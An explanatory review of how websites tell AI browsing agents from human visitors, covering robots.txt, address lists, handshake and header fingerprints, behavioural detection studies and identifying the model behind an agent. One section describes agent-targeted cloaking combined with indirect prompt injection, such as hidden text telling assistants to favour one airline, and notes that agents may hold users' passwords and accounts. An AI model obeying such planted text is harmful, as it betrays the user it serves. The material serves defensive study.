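# Telling AI agents from human visitors on the web, and attacks that target agents alone

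## How a website tells its visitors apart

Website owners have long wanted to treat human visitors and programs differently. In 1994 Martijn Koster defined a file in which site owners could ask search engines' programs to leave certain pages alone. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have since made this distinction less clear, because they can visit pages on a person's behalf. For example, someone who wants to compare flights can ask an assistant to do it, and the assistant opens the airline's page. AI bots made up 8.7% of all web-page traffic in 2025, according to a figure from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026).

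The airline may want to know whether a visitor is a person or a program so that it can turn away programs that copy its fares, charge them, or give them a plainer page that they read more reliably. An attacker can use the same knowledge to show AI agents a harmful page and every human visitor a harmless one.

### The automated visitors

Some programs visit an airline's site because a user has just asked an AI about a flight. Others visit weeks before the question, or have nothing to do with AI.

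| Visitor | What it does at the airline's site | Name it may give |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages in advance, as material for training a language model | GPTBot, ClaudeBot |
| Search crawler | Collects pages in advance, for an index that an assistant consults later | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot |
| On-demand fetcher | Retrieves a page at the moment the user asks | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User |
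| Browsing agent in the cloud | Operates a browser on a company's computers: enters cities and dates, reads the results | Google-Agent |
| Browsing agent on the user's own machine | Does the same work in a browser on the user's laptop | Often only that of an ordinary browser |
| Older scripted bot | Follows fixed instructions with no language model, for instance to copy fares every hour | The name of a tool such as curl, or any other |

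The sample strings in Mozilla's *User Agent* include "curl/7.64.1", which names a command-line download tool and its version. OpenAI and Anthropic each run separately named programs for training, search and live questions, so that a site can admit one and exclude another. In March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its documentation as the name for agents that run on Google's infrastructure.

A browsing agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that connects the model to a browser. The harness gives the model a screenshot of the page, the page's underlying structure, or both. The model picks an action, such as typing a city into a box, and the harness carries it out. The cycle then repeats with the changed page. Most such agents use a real browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, so their browsers have much in common with a person's.

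The assistant may also answer the flight question without visiting the airline's website. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes live retrieval from answers that draw on an index, which may belong to the AI company or to an outside search engine. With an index, the airline has no visit to inspect when the user asks. It could only have recognised the crawler that visited earlier to fill the index.

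### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Koster's file, robots.txt, is still the main way for a site to tell crawlers which pages it wants them to avoid. *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made the convention a formal internet standard. The file sits at a fixed address on the site and groups its rules under crawlers' names. A crawler follows the rules in the group that matches its name. If no group matches, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, no rules apply. Where two rules cover the same page, the more specific one applies. An airline could thus bar GPTBot from the whole site and all other crawlers from the booking pages only.

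A robots.txt file can't stop a visitor that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt binds a program that acts on a user's request. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file, including Claude-User. OpenAI says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts each visit. Its documentation had applied them to ChatGPT-User until 9 December 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers, which include Google-Agent, generally ignore the file. The argument that a user starts the visit has some force, since a person's browser doesn't check robots.txt either. But a site can't use the file to refuse visits from fetchers that ignore it. In the first half of 2026, about 15%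 of the page fetchers that the monitoring company TollBit identified in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed, PPC Land reported.

### One visit, from first contact to last click

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sorts the evidence a site has about a visitor into four classes: the visitor's declared name, its network address, the technical fingerprint of its connection and browser, and its behaviour over time.

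The airline sees an agent's network address first, because the agent's machine must open a connection before it can request anything. A visitor cannot invent an address, because the airline's reply would go to someone else, but it can route its traffic through another machine and appear under that machine's address. The airline can look up the address it sees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish the addresses that their bots use, and OpenAI keeps a separate list for each bot. A visitor that calls itself ChatGPT-User and connects from an address on the ChatGPT-User list has a verified identity rather than only a declared one.

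A match with an operator's published list of addresses confirms the agent's name. Without a match, the visitor could be a person, a forger, or a genuine agent whose operator publishes no list. An agent on the user's own laptop connects from the user's home, so the airline can't use the address to distinguish the agent from the user. Even among on-demand fetchers, verified visits can be unevenly distributed. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined one site's logs from 27 October 2026, in which Cloudflare marks the bots it can verify. Nearly all the verified fetches came from ChatGPT-User, under 0.2% came from Claude-User, and none came from Perplexity-User. Perplexity's fetcher may not have visited the site, or it may have visited without passing the check.

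Next, the two machines agree on how to encrypt the connection, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, along with other settings. Programs differ in what they send, so the airline can condense the message into a short code and compare it with the codes of known browsers and tools. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that records this exchange for every visit, and their results show that it is easy to misread. Six agents fell into two groups by their preferred encryption method. Chromium changes that preference depending on whether the processor has hardware support for one of the methods, so the groups probably reflect the computers the agents ran on.

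The agent then requests the fares page. Its request includes short labelled lines called headers, one of which is the User-Agent string, where the visiting software identifies itself. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, printed the headers that ChatGPT's browsing agent sent when it opened a test page. The User-Agent string named Chrome 138 on a Mac and did not mention ChatGPT, but another header gave the platform as Linux. A site could have detected the contradiction by comparing the two headers, but would have counted the agent as another Mac user if it relied on the string alone. The request also carried a cryptographic signature tied to chatgpt.com, which lets a site confirm the operator regardless of what the string contains.

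Willison's site, like many others, used an intermediary, a company that receives visitors' connections and passes their requests on to the site. The intermediary handles the address and the handshake directly, and it often decides who gets through.

Anyone can put any name in a User-Agent string. In August 2026 GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, described programs that used six AI crawler names from four companies while they searched for passwords and access keys. Their ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's exactly. Another of the names, Google-Extended, is used only in robots.txt and no Google crawler sends it, so every request under that name was forged. The traffic came from 824 addresses, none of which appeared on the companies' published lists. Checking addresses against those lists would therefore have caught all of the programs that a check of names alone would have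 admitted.

It is unclear how common such forgery is. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, put the rate at 5.7% of requests under AI crawlers' names in 2025. DataDome, a competitor, found a rate of nearly 2.4% for PerplexityBot in February 2026, the highest for any AI bot in its data. The two companies observe different traffic, which could explain the gap.

Programs also identify themselves as ordinary browsers, so the absence of a bot name is weak evidence that a visitor is human. Seiden and colleagues set up 20 websites full of invented facts and gave each distinct visitor its own version, so one might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. After two months they asked chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that repeated one visitor's version had very probably drawn on what that visitor collected. The researchers required at least two matching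 details, because a single match could arise by chance about once in a thousand times. Many chatbots relied on visitors with the User-Agent string of a normal browser, and some rotated through several such strings.

Once the airline sends the page, the page's scripts run in the visitor's browser and can collect more technical evidence. They can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. Wang and colleagues derived 418 numerical features from such properties. Chen and colleagues note that the major AI companies' crawlers fetch pages without running their scripts, so a site can't collect this evidence from them.

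Software can falsify most of this. Chen and colleagues took their own measurements with a simple fetching program that reproduces Chrome's handshake. The airline has no published list to check a fingerprint against, so it has to look for inconsistencies, such as a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but has a download tool's handshake. A browsing agent that drives a real copy of Chrome may show no such inconsistency. Its fingerprint is genuine, and it identifies the browser but doesn't show whether a person or a model is operating it.

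A visitor's behaviour gives more direct evidence of whether it is a person or an agent. To search for flights, an agent has to fill in two cities and a date, press a button and scroll through the results. The page's scripts can log key presses and releases, scrolling and the pointer's path; Kang and colleagues' script records the pointer up to about 60 times a second. A person types at uneven intervals, while an agent may enter a whole city name at once or jump to a button with no pointer movement in between. Even without scripts, a server can time an agent's requests, which may come in bursts with long pauses while the model computes its next step.

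A harness could be made to imitate a human pace, and the airline has no record that would expose the imitation. It can only judge how closely a visit resembles those of known people and known agents. Wang and colleagues found that this judgement was almost free of errors in the laboratory. But the airline can observe behaviour only after the fares page has loaded, so to refuse an agent on first contact, or to send it a different page, it must decide from the address, the handshake and the headers.

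### When the page depends on the visitor

A site that has recognised an agent may deny it access by returning an error message, presenting a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, or not responding. It may instead send the agent a different page from the one a person would get.

Cloaking means serving different content at the same address depending on who seems to be requesting it. Search spammers have used it for more than two decades. In agent-targeted cloaking, an AI agent receives content that a person would not. The agent's copy of the fares page might leave out some flights, show other prices, or add a paragraph of advertising. The motive is not always hostile. Some sites send a simplified text version that language models handle more easily, and others send decoy text to programs that copy their content.

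In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system will read, to redirect it from its user's task. A mild case would be a sentence on the fares page that tells assistants to recommend one airline whatever the price. The instructions can be on a page that every visitor receives, perhaps formatted so that people can't see them, and a cloaked page need not contain any instructions. An attacker who combines injection with cloaking can show the instructions only to agents, so a person who inspects the page won't find them. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that a browsing agent may have access to the user's stored passwords, email and financial accounts, so the possible damage goes well beyond a bad flight recommendation.

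The user has no direct way to notice any of this, because only the agent reads the page and the user sees just a short answer, such as three flights with their prices. In search spam, Chen and colleagues observe, the person who clicked on a result landed on the cloaked page and so saw it themselves. An agent can report that a site refused it, but if the site sends an altered page, the agent has no second copy to compare it with.

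A suspicious user who opened the airline's page to check would see the version served to people. If the prices differed from those the agent saw, the fares might have changed since its visit, and pages also vary between visits because of rotating advertisements and tests of new designs. A sound comparison needs both versions of the page loaded at nearly the same moment, and repeated loads to show how much the page changes by itself. Users who run an agent on their own machine can check somewhat better because they can watch the page as the agent works, but they would still miss text that is in the page's structure and not displayed on the screen.

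### How researchers score a detector

Detection studies mostly report precision, recall and F1. Suppose the airline receives 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people. A detector flags 90 visits as agents, 80 of them correctly.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 visits come from agents, and a detector flags 90 visits, 80 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged visits that really were agents, here 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of agent visits that the detector caught, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.84. It reaches 1 only when both are perfect and is low if either is low, so flagging every visit would not produce a good F1. Accuracy, the share of all visits classified correctly, is a more lenient measure. This detector's accuracy is 97%, but one that never flagged anything would still reach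 90%. When a classifier also has to name the particular agent, researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for each agent and usually average each measure across agents.

Precision depends heavily on how common agents are. The detector in the example wrongly flags 10 of 900 people, or about 1.1%. If the airline had 10,000 visits and still only 100 agents, that error rate would produce 110 false alarms. Recall would stay at 0.80, but precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.42, and most of the visitors the airline turned away as agents would be people.

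## Laboratory comparisons of agents and people

In 2026 four research groups tested how well a website can tell browsing agents from people. Each group collected visits that it knew came from either an agent or a person, trained classifiers on some of them and tested the classifiers on the rest. The best classifiers made almost no errors and relied mainly on how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the pointer. The groups set visitors different tasks and differed in whose computers the visitors used, and these choices partly explain some of the high scores.

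### Four experiments

FP-Agent, an experiment by Wang and colleagues, has the most agent visits of these comparisons. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart, and replying to a forum discussion with a summary. Seven browsing agents each went through the site 1,000 times. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, and Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source, so the researchers could compare their measurements with the agents' code. Each visit had its own copy of the site at a random address, which kept stray visitors out of the data.

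For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. That should give 504 sessions, but Wang and colleagues report 546 and don't explain the difference.

Kang and colleagues, who called their system MARK, sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each. They also sent 30 human participants through the pages and ran 30 sessions with each of three conventional crawlers. The pages contained small puzzles. Two of them looked identical, but only one accepted the visitor's input. Another showed a button only while the pointer rested on a panel, and the last page delayed its confirmation message by 1.5 to 3 seconds. Agents and people followed the same rule, which was to visit each page once, do something natural there, and move on. Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same OpenAI model, so that differences among them would come from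 the harness and not the model. The other three came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each ran on its own company's model.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, compared agents and people using data from separate sources. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome on ten kinds of web task, such as filling in a form or logging in. Their human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs. They generated data for 5,000 ordinary bots by drawing each bot's typing speed, click length and other traits from probability distributions, rather than by running programs on a site.

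*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared twelve people, three agents and six real scripted bots as they shopped for a Wi-Fi adapter, a USB drive and a wireless mouse in a test shop. Some of the bots operated the browser through the same software as the agents, but followed fixed rules instead of using a language model.

| Study | Agents | People | Ordinary bots | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
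| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students on their own computers, 546 sessions | None | F1 of 0.82 from browser fingerprints, 0.9994 from behaviour, 1.0 from both |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 sessions each | 30 participants on a researcher's laptop | 3 crawlers, 30 sessions each | 100% accuracy on agents and people from all evidence combined |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude only, 1,025 sessions | Public recordings of CAPTCHA solving | 5,000 synthetic bots | F1 of 1.0 for agents once they had their own class |
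| Xu and Li | 3 agents, 72 visits each | 12 participants on their own devices, 72 visits | 6 scripted bots, 72 visits each | All 24 human test visits identified; best classifier correct on all 600 test visits |

### Where the scores came from

The FP-Agent classifier labelled each visitor as a person or as one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues trained it on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 with 50 measures of behaviour alone, and 1.0 with both. The score of 0.9994 is consistent with one wrong label in about 1,500 test sessions. The researchers also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls on the same site, and these fully blocked only one of the seven agents.

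Browser fingerprints did worse because some agents shared them. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all ran on the researchers' MacBook and had identical fingerprints there. Atlas ran only on the MacBook, so it produced more of the training sessions with that fingerprint than either of the others. The classifier therefore labelled every visitor with that fingerprint as Atlas.

No student's fingerprint matched an agent's. But the students used their own computers, while the local agents ran on three laboratory machines, so the classifier could separate the two groups by recognising those machines. If a student had installed Claude for Chrome on her own laptop, she and the agent could have had the same fingerprint. Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap may well occur in practice. The cloud agents were easier to recognise, again because of their machines. For instance, ChatGPT Agent's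 browser always listed a single font and 13 processor cores, which describes OpenAI's servers at the time more than the agent itself.

Kang and colleagues scored each kind of evidence separately. Request timing alone identified 86% of visitors correctly, headers 82%, and connection data 77%. Behaviour identified every visitor, so adding the other evidence could not improve the result. The perfect score excludes the three crawlers, which don't run a page's scripts and so left no record of behaviour. The researchers also omitted them from the combined test. The crawlers were still easy to recognise, with F1 scores of at least 0.98 from each of timing, headers and connection data.

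The headers of the first request were enough to expose several agents. Nearly all requests from AutoGen and all those from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents included a header that named "HeadlessChrome", a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no ordinary browser produces. Skyvern's headers looked most like a person's. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents were so alike in their headers and connections that the classifier never identified Gemini from either. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. The resemblance could also come from the experiment, because developers who use Claude's or Gemini's computer-use tools generally supply the browser, and the researchers may have given both the same one.

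MARK has the reverse of FP-Agent's problem with machines, because all its human participants used the same laptop, which belonged to a member of the team. Kang and colleagues did this to protect the participants' privacy. A classifier that recognised the laptop would have identified every person in the experiment as human. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to a particular machine, the F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on connection data and from 0.95 to 0.94 on headers, and stayed at 1.0 on behaviour.

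### Why agents act differently on a page

When a person clicks a button, the mouse or trackpad reports the hand's position many times a second. The operating system passes these reports to the browser, which turns them into a stream of events that the page's scripts can record. A browsing agent usually has no such device. Its model outputs a click action, and the harness sends the browser a command through automation software, commonly Playwright, a programming library from Microsoft, or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface through which other programs can control Chrome. The command specifies a result, such as a click on a button or text in a field. The browser produces that result and only the events that go with it, so the record lacks most of the events that a hand would have produced on the way.

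Agents and people differed most clearly in how they typed. In FP-Agent, ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude for Chrome normally set the content of a field directly, so the browser recorded only that the value had changed. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus produced keystrokes, but faster than any person could type. The average gap between keys was 5 milliseconds for Browser Use, 10 for Skyvern and 1 for Manus, compared with 120 for the students. The students' gaps also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 for each of these three agents. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

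The code of the open-source agents explains some of these numbers. Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with pauses of 10 milliseconds, almost exactly as measured. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds, but the page recorded about 5. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued events and then processed them in bursts. If so, an agent's typing rhythm depends partly on how busy the browser is and could vary between computers.

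Some of the agents' habits resembled human ones but had different causes. Skyvern and Manus pressed the delete key about as often as the students, who were presumably correcting mistakes. Skyvern would type a complete answer, delete it and type another with the same meaning, perhaps because its model had proposed several versions. Manus pressed delete before it began typing, apparently to clear the field.

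An experiment on a different website found the same differences in typing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on a questionnaire in February 2026, with 270 runs in total. Google's agent refused every time. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck on a version of the survey that blocked pasting. Anthropic's agent entered text without producing any keyboard events and could complete that version. The survey also asked which AI tools the respondent had used, and the agents acknowledged using one in 61 of the 63 questionnaires they completed.

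A user's instructions can change these patterns. In FP-Agent's forum task, the researchers told all seven agents to type their reply rather than paste it. Only Claude changed its method, switching to individual keystrokes less than a millisecond apart.

### Scrolling and what the model is given

How an agent scrolls depends partly on what its harness gives the model. The page's code lists a button even when it is off screen, so an agent that reads the code can go straight to the button. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll down a little and take another screenshot to look for it.

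Wang and colleagues observed both patterns. Skyvern and Manus jumped instantly to the same places on the page, visit after visit. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled down in separate steps. Browser Use did both. The students scrolled for longer and less regularly than most of the agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students did.

The researchers infer from this that the first group worked from the page's code and the second from screenshots. Skyvern is a partial exception. Kang and colleagues class it as relying mainly on screenshots, although it also extracts a list of the page's buttons and fields. It operates the browser through Playwright, which by default brings an element into view before clicking. Its jumps may therefore come from the automation software, whatever input its model used.

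Results on two of MARK's puzzles suggest other differences in the agents' design. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appears when the pointer rests on a panel. AutoGen reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page's elements that browsers provide to screen readers for blind users, and Browser Use reads the page's code. Either source may have listed the button before it was visible. The other four agents skipped the last page, which had a delayed confirmation message, in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues think this is because these agents plan all their steps in advance and the last step is the easiest to drop. That is plausible, but every run used the same order of pages, so the experiment can't show whether the agents skipped that page because of its position or its content.

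### Do agents move the pointer?

The studies appear to disagree about how agents move the pointer. In FP-Agent, no agent moved it along a path. The page recorded one movement event at the place of the click, followed immediately by the press and release of the button. The students' pointers left a continuous trail, and its curvature was one of the strongest signs that a visitor was human.

Kang and colleagues, by contrast, report real pointer movement by the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, with paths of more than 150 pixels on the first type of page. AutoGen and Skyvern moved the pointer much less. (On Skyvern the paper is inconsistent: the text gives it the shortest paths of all, while the caption of a chart calls its behaviour human-like.)

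Both results could be correct. Kang and colleagues measured the total length of the pointer's path, and a pointer that leaps between two buttons 150 pixels apart still adds 150 pixels to that length. A reader would need the number of positions the page recorded in between to tell a leap from a movement, but the paper doesn't give it. The two groups also tested different products. For example, Wang and colleagues used Claude's browser extension, while Kang and colleagues used Claude's computer-use tool, which issues mouse and keyboard actions based on screenshots.

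Choudhary and colleagues define pointer jumps in two ways. In the main text, a jump is a movement of more than 100 pixels in less than 50 milliseconds, shortly before a click. None of their 1,025 agent sessions contained one. In an appendix, they count every movement of more than 100 pixels, however long it took, and describe a jump followed by a click as typical of automation. An agent's pointer may rest for several seconds while the model computes its next step. If the pointer then jumps across the page, the time between the two recorded positions is much longer than 50 milliseconds, so the jump would not count under the first definition. The zero in the main text is therefore compatible with what Wang and colleagues saw.

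In Xu and Li's test shop, people generally moved the pointer and scrolled more than the agents and bots did. All four studies are consistent with people leaving a dense trail of pointer positions between clicks, and the agents tested so far leaving a sparse trail or none. An agent's behavior depends on its harness and could change with an update.

### Whether detectors recognise AI or automation

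Most commercial bot detection sorts visitors into humans and bots. To test how such detectors handle agents, Choudhary and colleagues trained four of them only on people and synthetic bots, then ran them on the 1,025 agent sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. SAINT, a more elaborate neural network for data in tables, classified 34.5% as human, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, 30.0%. XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, classified none as human.

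Choudhary and colleagues then trained detectors with a third class for agents. These detectors correctly labeled every agent session in the test data, in ten repetitions with each of three types of classifier. They conclude that the two-class design caused the earlier errors, because it has no category for a visitor that is neither a person nor a conventional bot.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The new detectors had a third class, but unlike the old ones, they had also seen agents during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the third class closed the gap. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-class detector would have caught the agents if its training data had included them under the label "bot". The third class is still useful because it separates agents from other bots, which a site needs to do if it wants to serve a customer's assistant and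 refuse a program that copies its prices.

The figures of 30 to 39% also depend on the synthetic bots, because the detectors learned the boundary between human and bot from them. With other bots, that boundary could have been different. This applies even to the two highest figures, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as independent of how they simulated the bots because the people and the agents were real.

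The researchers in the same study expected agents to differ from both people and ordinary bots in their rhythm of long pauses for the model and short bursts of action, and they designed four features to capture it. They then removed features from the classifier one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss least affected performance. The classifier still caught every agent after all four pause features had been removed. Two features, how often the page recorded pointer movement and how much the length of clicks varied, were enough to catch every agent. Both reflect how automation software operates a browser. Even when the researchers had the agent replay recorded human pointer movements through Playwright, the full classifier identified all 524 sessions. They conclude that their detector recognises automation software rather than machine reasoning, and they expect it would probably miss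 agents whose input reaches the browser by another route.

Agents do pause between requests. In MARK, the ChatGPT agent sent requests in short bursts with long gaps between them, and request timing alone identified it with an F1 of 0.95. In Xu and Li's shop, the typical gap between an agent's requests was 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots. Choudhary and colleagues showed that a detector can do without timing when it has better evidence. Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter.

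The human recordings are a bigger problem for the three-class study. People solving a CAPTCHA use only the mouse, whereas the agents also typed, scrolled and moved between pages, so a classifier could score well by learning which task a visitor had been given. The researchers checked for this by removing every feature connected with typing and scrolling, and the F1 for agents stayed at 1.0. This check doesn't address differences in how the data were recorded. At least some of the human data consist of pointer positions sampled at fixed intervals, from which the researchers reconstructed the clicks, while the agent data consist of events as the browser reported them. A different recording method could affect the two features that remained at the end, the rate of pointer events and the variation in click length. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence by itself, but FP-Agent and MARK recorded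 people and agents with the same scripts and found a similar contrast, so the result is probably not an artefact.

If detectors recognise automation software, they should have trouble telling an agent from a simple script that uses the same software. The bots in Xu and Li's shop, unlike synthetic bots, can test this. Their connection fingerprints were identical to those of agents that used the same tools. The researchers trained four classifiers on two of the shopping tasks and tested them on the third, with new participants. All four identified every human visit, and the only errors were between bots and agents. The two simplest classifiers mistook 47 and 46 of the 360 bot visits for agents. XGBoost mistook 7 of the 216 agent visits for bots, and a random forest made no errors. Visits with and without a language model therefore differed, chiefly in the amount and timing of activity, but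 the difference was harder to detect than the one between people and software.

### How far the human samples go

A site that turns away suspected agents needs to know how often it will also turn away people, and these experiments are too small to establish that. When a detector makes no errors on a sample of people, its true error rate can still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. That is about 10% for the 30 participants in MARK. It is about 12% for the 24 human test visits in Xu and Li's study, which came from only four people. FP-Agent tested about 109 human sessions, which gives a limit of nearly 3%. Even that limit is optimistic, because each student contributed several sessions and Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping a student's sessions together when they divided the data. The classifier may therefore have been tested on students whose other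 sessions were in its training data.

Where agents make up only 1% of visits, even a 3% error rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. Choudhary and colleagues, who had more human data, did record such errors. Their three-class detectors mislabeled 0.7% to 1.5% of people, almost always as bots.

The participants were also less varied than the visitors to a real website. FP-Agent's were all undergraduates at one university, and its tasks gave them little reason to paste anything. Whether anything was pasted was the most important behavioural feature in its combined classifier. People do paste, however. *A Penny for Your Prompts* collected 199 survey responses in the summer of 2025, before browsing agents were widely available, and 30.7% of them included at least one copy or paste. Some of those respondents were copying answers from a chatbot, but they were still people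 operating their own browsers. Wang and colleagues also found that their behavioural scores fell sharply on a task that was not in the classifier's training data.

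## Identifying the model behind an agent

A site that has recognised a visitor as an agent may still not know which language model is choosing the agent's actions. Knowing the harness isn't enough, because a harness such as Browser Use can run models from several companies. Security researchers care about the model because injected text that redirects one model may have no effect on another. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) compares the problem to identifying a computer's operating system, which intruders often do first to learn which known flaws to try.

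### Fourteen models in one harness

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model from an agent's actions alone. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives the model screenshots and carries out its actions through Playwright. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models and nine open models that the researchers hosted themselves. Because the harness was fixed, consistent differences between visits had to come from the models or the computers running them.

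Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, consisting of two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. A script in each page recorded and timed clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes. The researchers calculated 41 measures from each record, including the typical gap between actions and how widely clicks were spread across the page. They left out network addresses, headers and browser fingerprints.

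The best type of classifier, XGBoost, reached an average F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task set. Guessing would give about 0.07. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions, although the introduction presents it as an average over all 14 models. The lowest score was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the Amazon sets. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%, and GPT-5.4 between 68% and 92%.

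The classifier relied most on timing, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. It may therefore have been recognising the servers rather than the models, so Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three of the open models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on visits from one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on visits from the other. It still scored 0.70 to 0.73 without timing measures, where guessing would give 0.33, so the models also differ in what they do on a page. But the researchers didn't vary the servers' chips or location. An open model can run on anyone's hardware, so its pace on a live site may differ from its pace in the training data.

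Across the 14 models, accuracy on one set of Wikipedia questions had almost no correlation with how easy a model was to identify (r = 0.14), which suggests the classifier wasn't simply sorting models by ability. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and was only moderately identifiable. UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and was among the easiest to identify. However, it finished only 10 of the 75 questions, so the classifier may have recognised it partly by how it gets stuck.

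The average F1 score for identifying the model rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a site that wants to act on the model's identity first has to keep the agent active on its pages for a while. The score falls as the number of candidate models grows. On one of the Wikipedia sets, it was 0.97 with two candidates and 0.78 with 14.

### New harnesses, sites and models

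Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text along with screenshots, to see how much the fingerprint depends on the harness. The table shows the average F1 on one Wikipedia set and one Amazon set. Guessing among six models would give 0.17.

| Harness in the training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
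| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

A classifier trained on only one harness is useless on the other, but training on both restores most of the accuracy. Kang and colleagues could also tell apart the three harnesses they ran on one model. A site therefore has to train its classifier on each model within each harness.

That is laborious but inexpensive. Collecting all the visits for the main experiment took about three days and cost $2,890 in model provider fees, and retraining the classifier took about three seconds.

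The fingerprint also depends on the site and the task. A classifier trained on one of two sets of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 to 0.50 on the other. Training on both sets raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.81. Scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.30 when a classifier was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse. A site operator would therefore need to train a classifier on agents doing a variety of tasks on its own pages, rather than reuse one built elsewhere.

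New models are harder still to identify, and a site could easily mistake one for a model it already knows. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could tell that the omitted model's visits came from an unfamiliar model. They measured the chance that a random visit from the unknown model looks less familiar than a random visit from a known one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite had been the easiest to identify when the classifier was trained on it, but it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, which means its visits tended to look more familiar than those of models the classifier had seen.

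### Random delays and uniform prompts

Timing may carry most of the signal, but adding random pauses between actions hid the model only at first. The classifier's scores dropped sharply as the pauses grew longer, but largely recovered on all four task sets once the researchers retrained it on delayed visits. The retrained classifier relied more on evidence that pauses don't change, such as where the agent clicks, how often it follows links, and how much of its typing consists of keys like Enter. Some of the variation in timing also remained despite the pauses.

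The researchers also gave four open models in Browser Use the same browsing instructions, to reduce the differences between them, and tested them on one of the Amazon sets. The average F1 of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44 on visits made under the uniform prompt. Retraining on such visits raised it to 0.96. The models had changed their behaviour, but each still followed the common procedure in its own way. A classifier trained on visits from both prompts scored about 0.9 on either.

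Retraining requires labelled visits made under the same protection, so it would be harder against a prompt that an agent's developer keeps private or changes often. Both protections also left the model in control of its clicks and keystrokes. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a harness that itself standardises click positions, timing and the order of actions.

### Asking questions and watching encrypted traffic

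The LLMmap tool identifies a model by asking it questions. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way regardless of an application developer's instructions. With eight questions, their classifier distinguished 42 model versions with 95% accuracy in simulated applications whose instructions it had not seen in training. With three questions, it reached 90% accuracy.

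Asking a model its name is unreliable. Several open models gave the name of an OpenAI model, probably because their developers had trained them on its output. But even a wrong answer or the wording of a refusal can be characteristic of a particular model.

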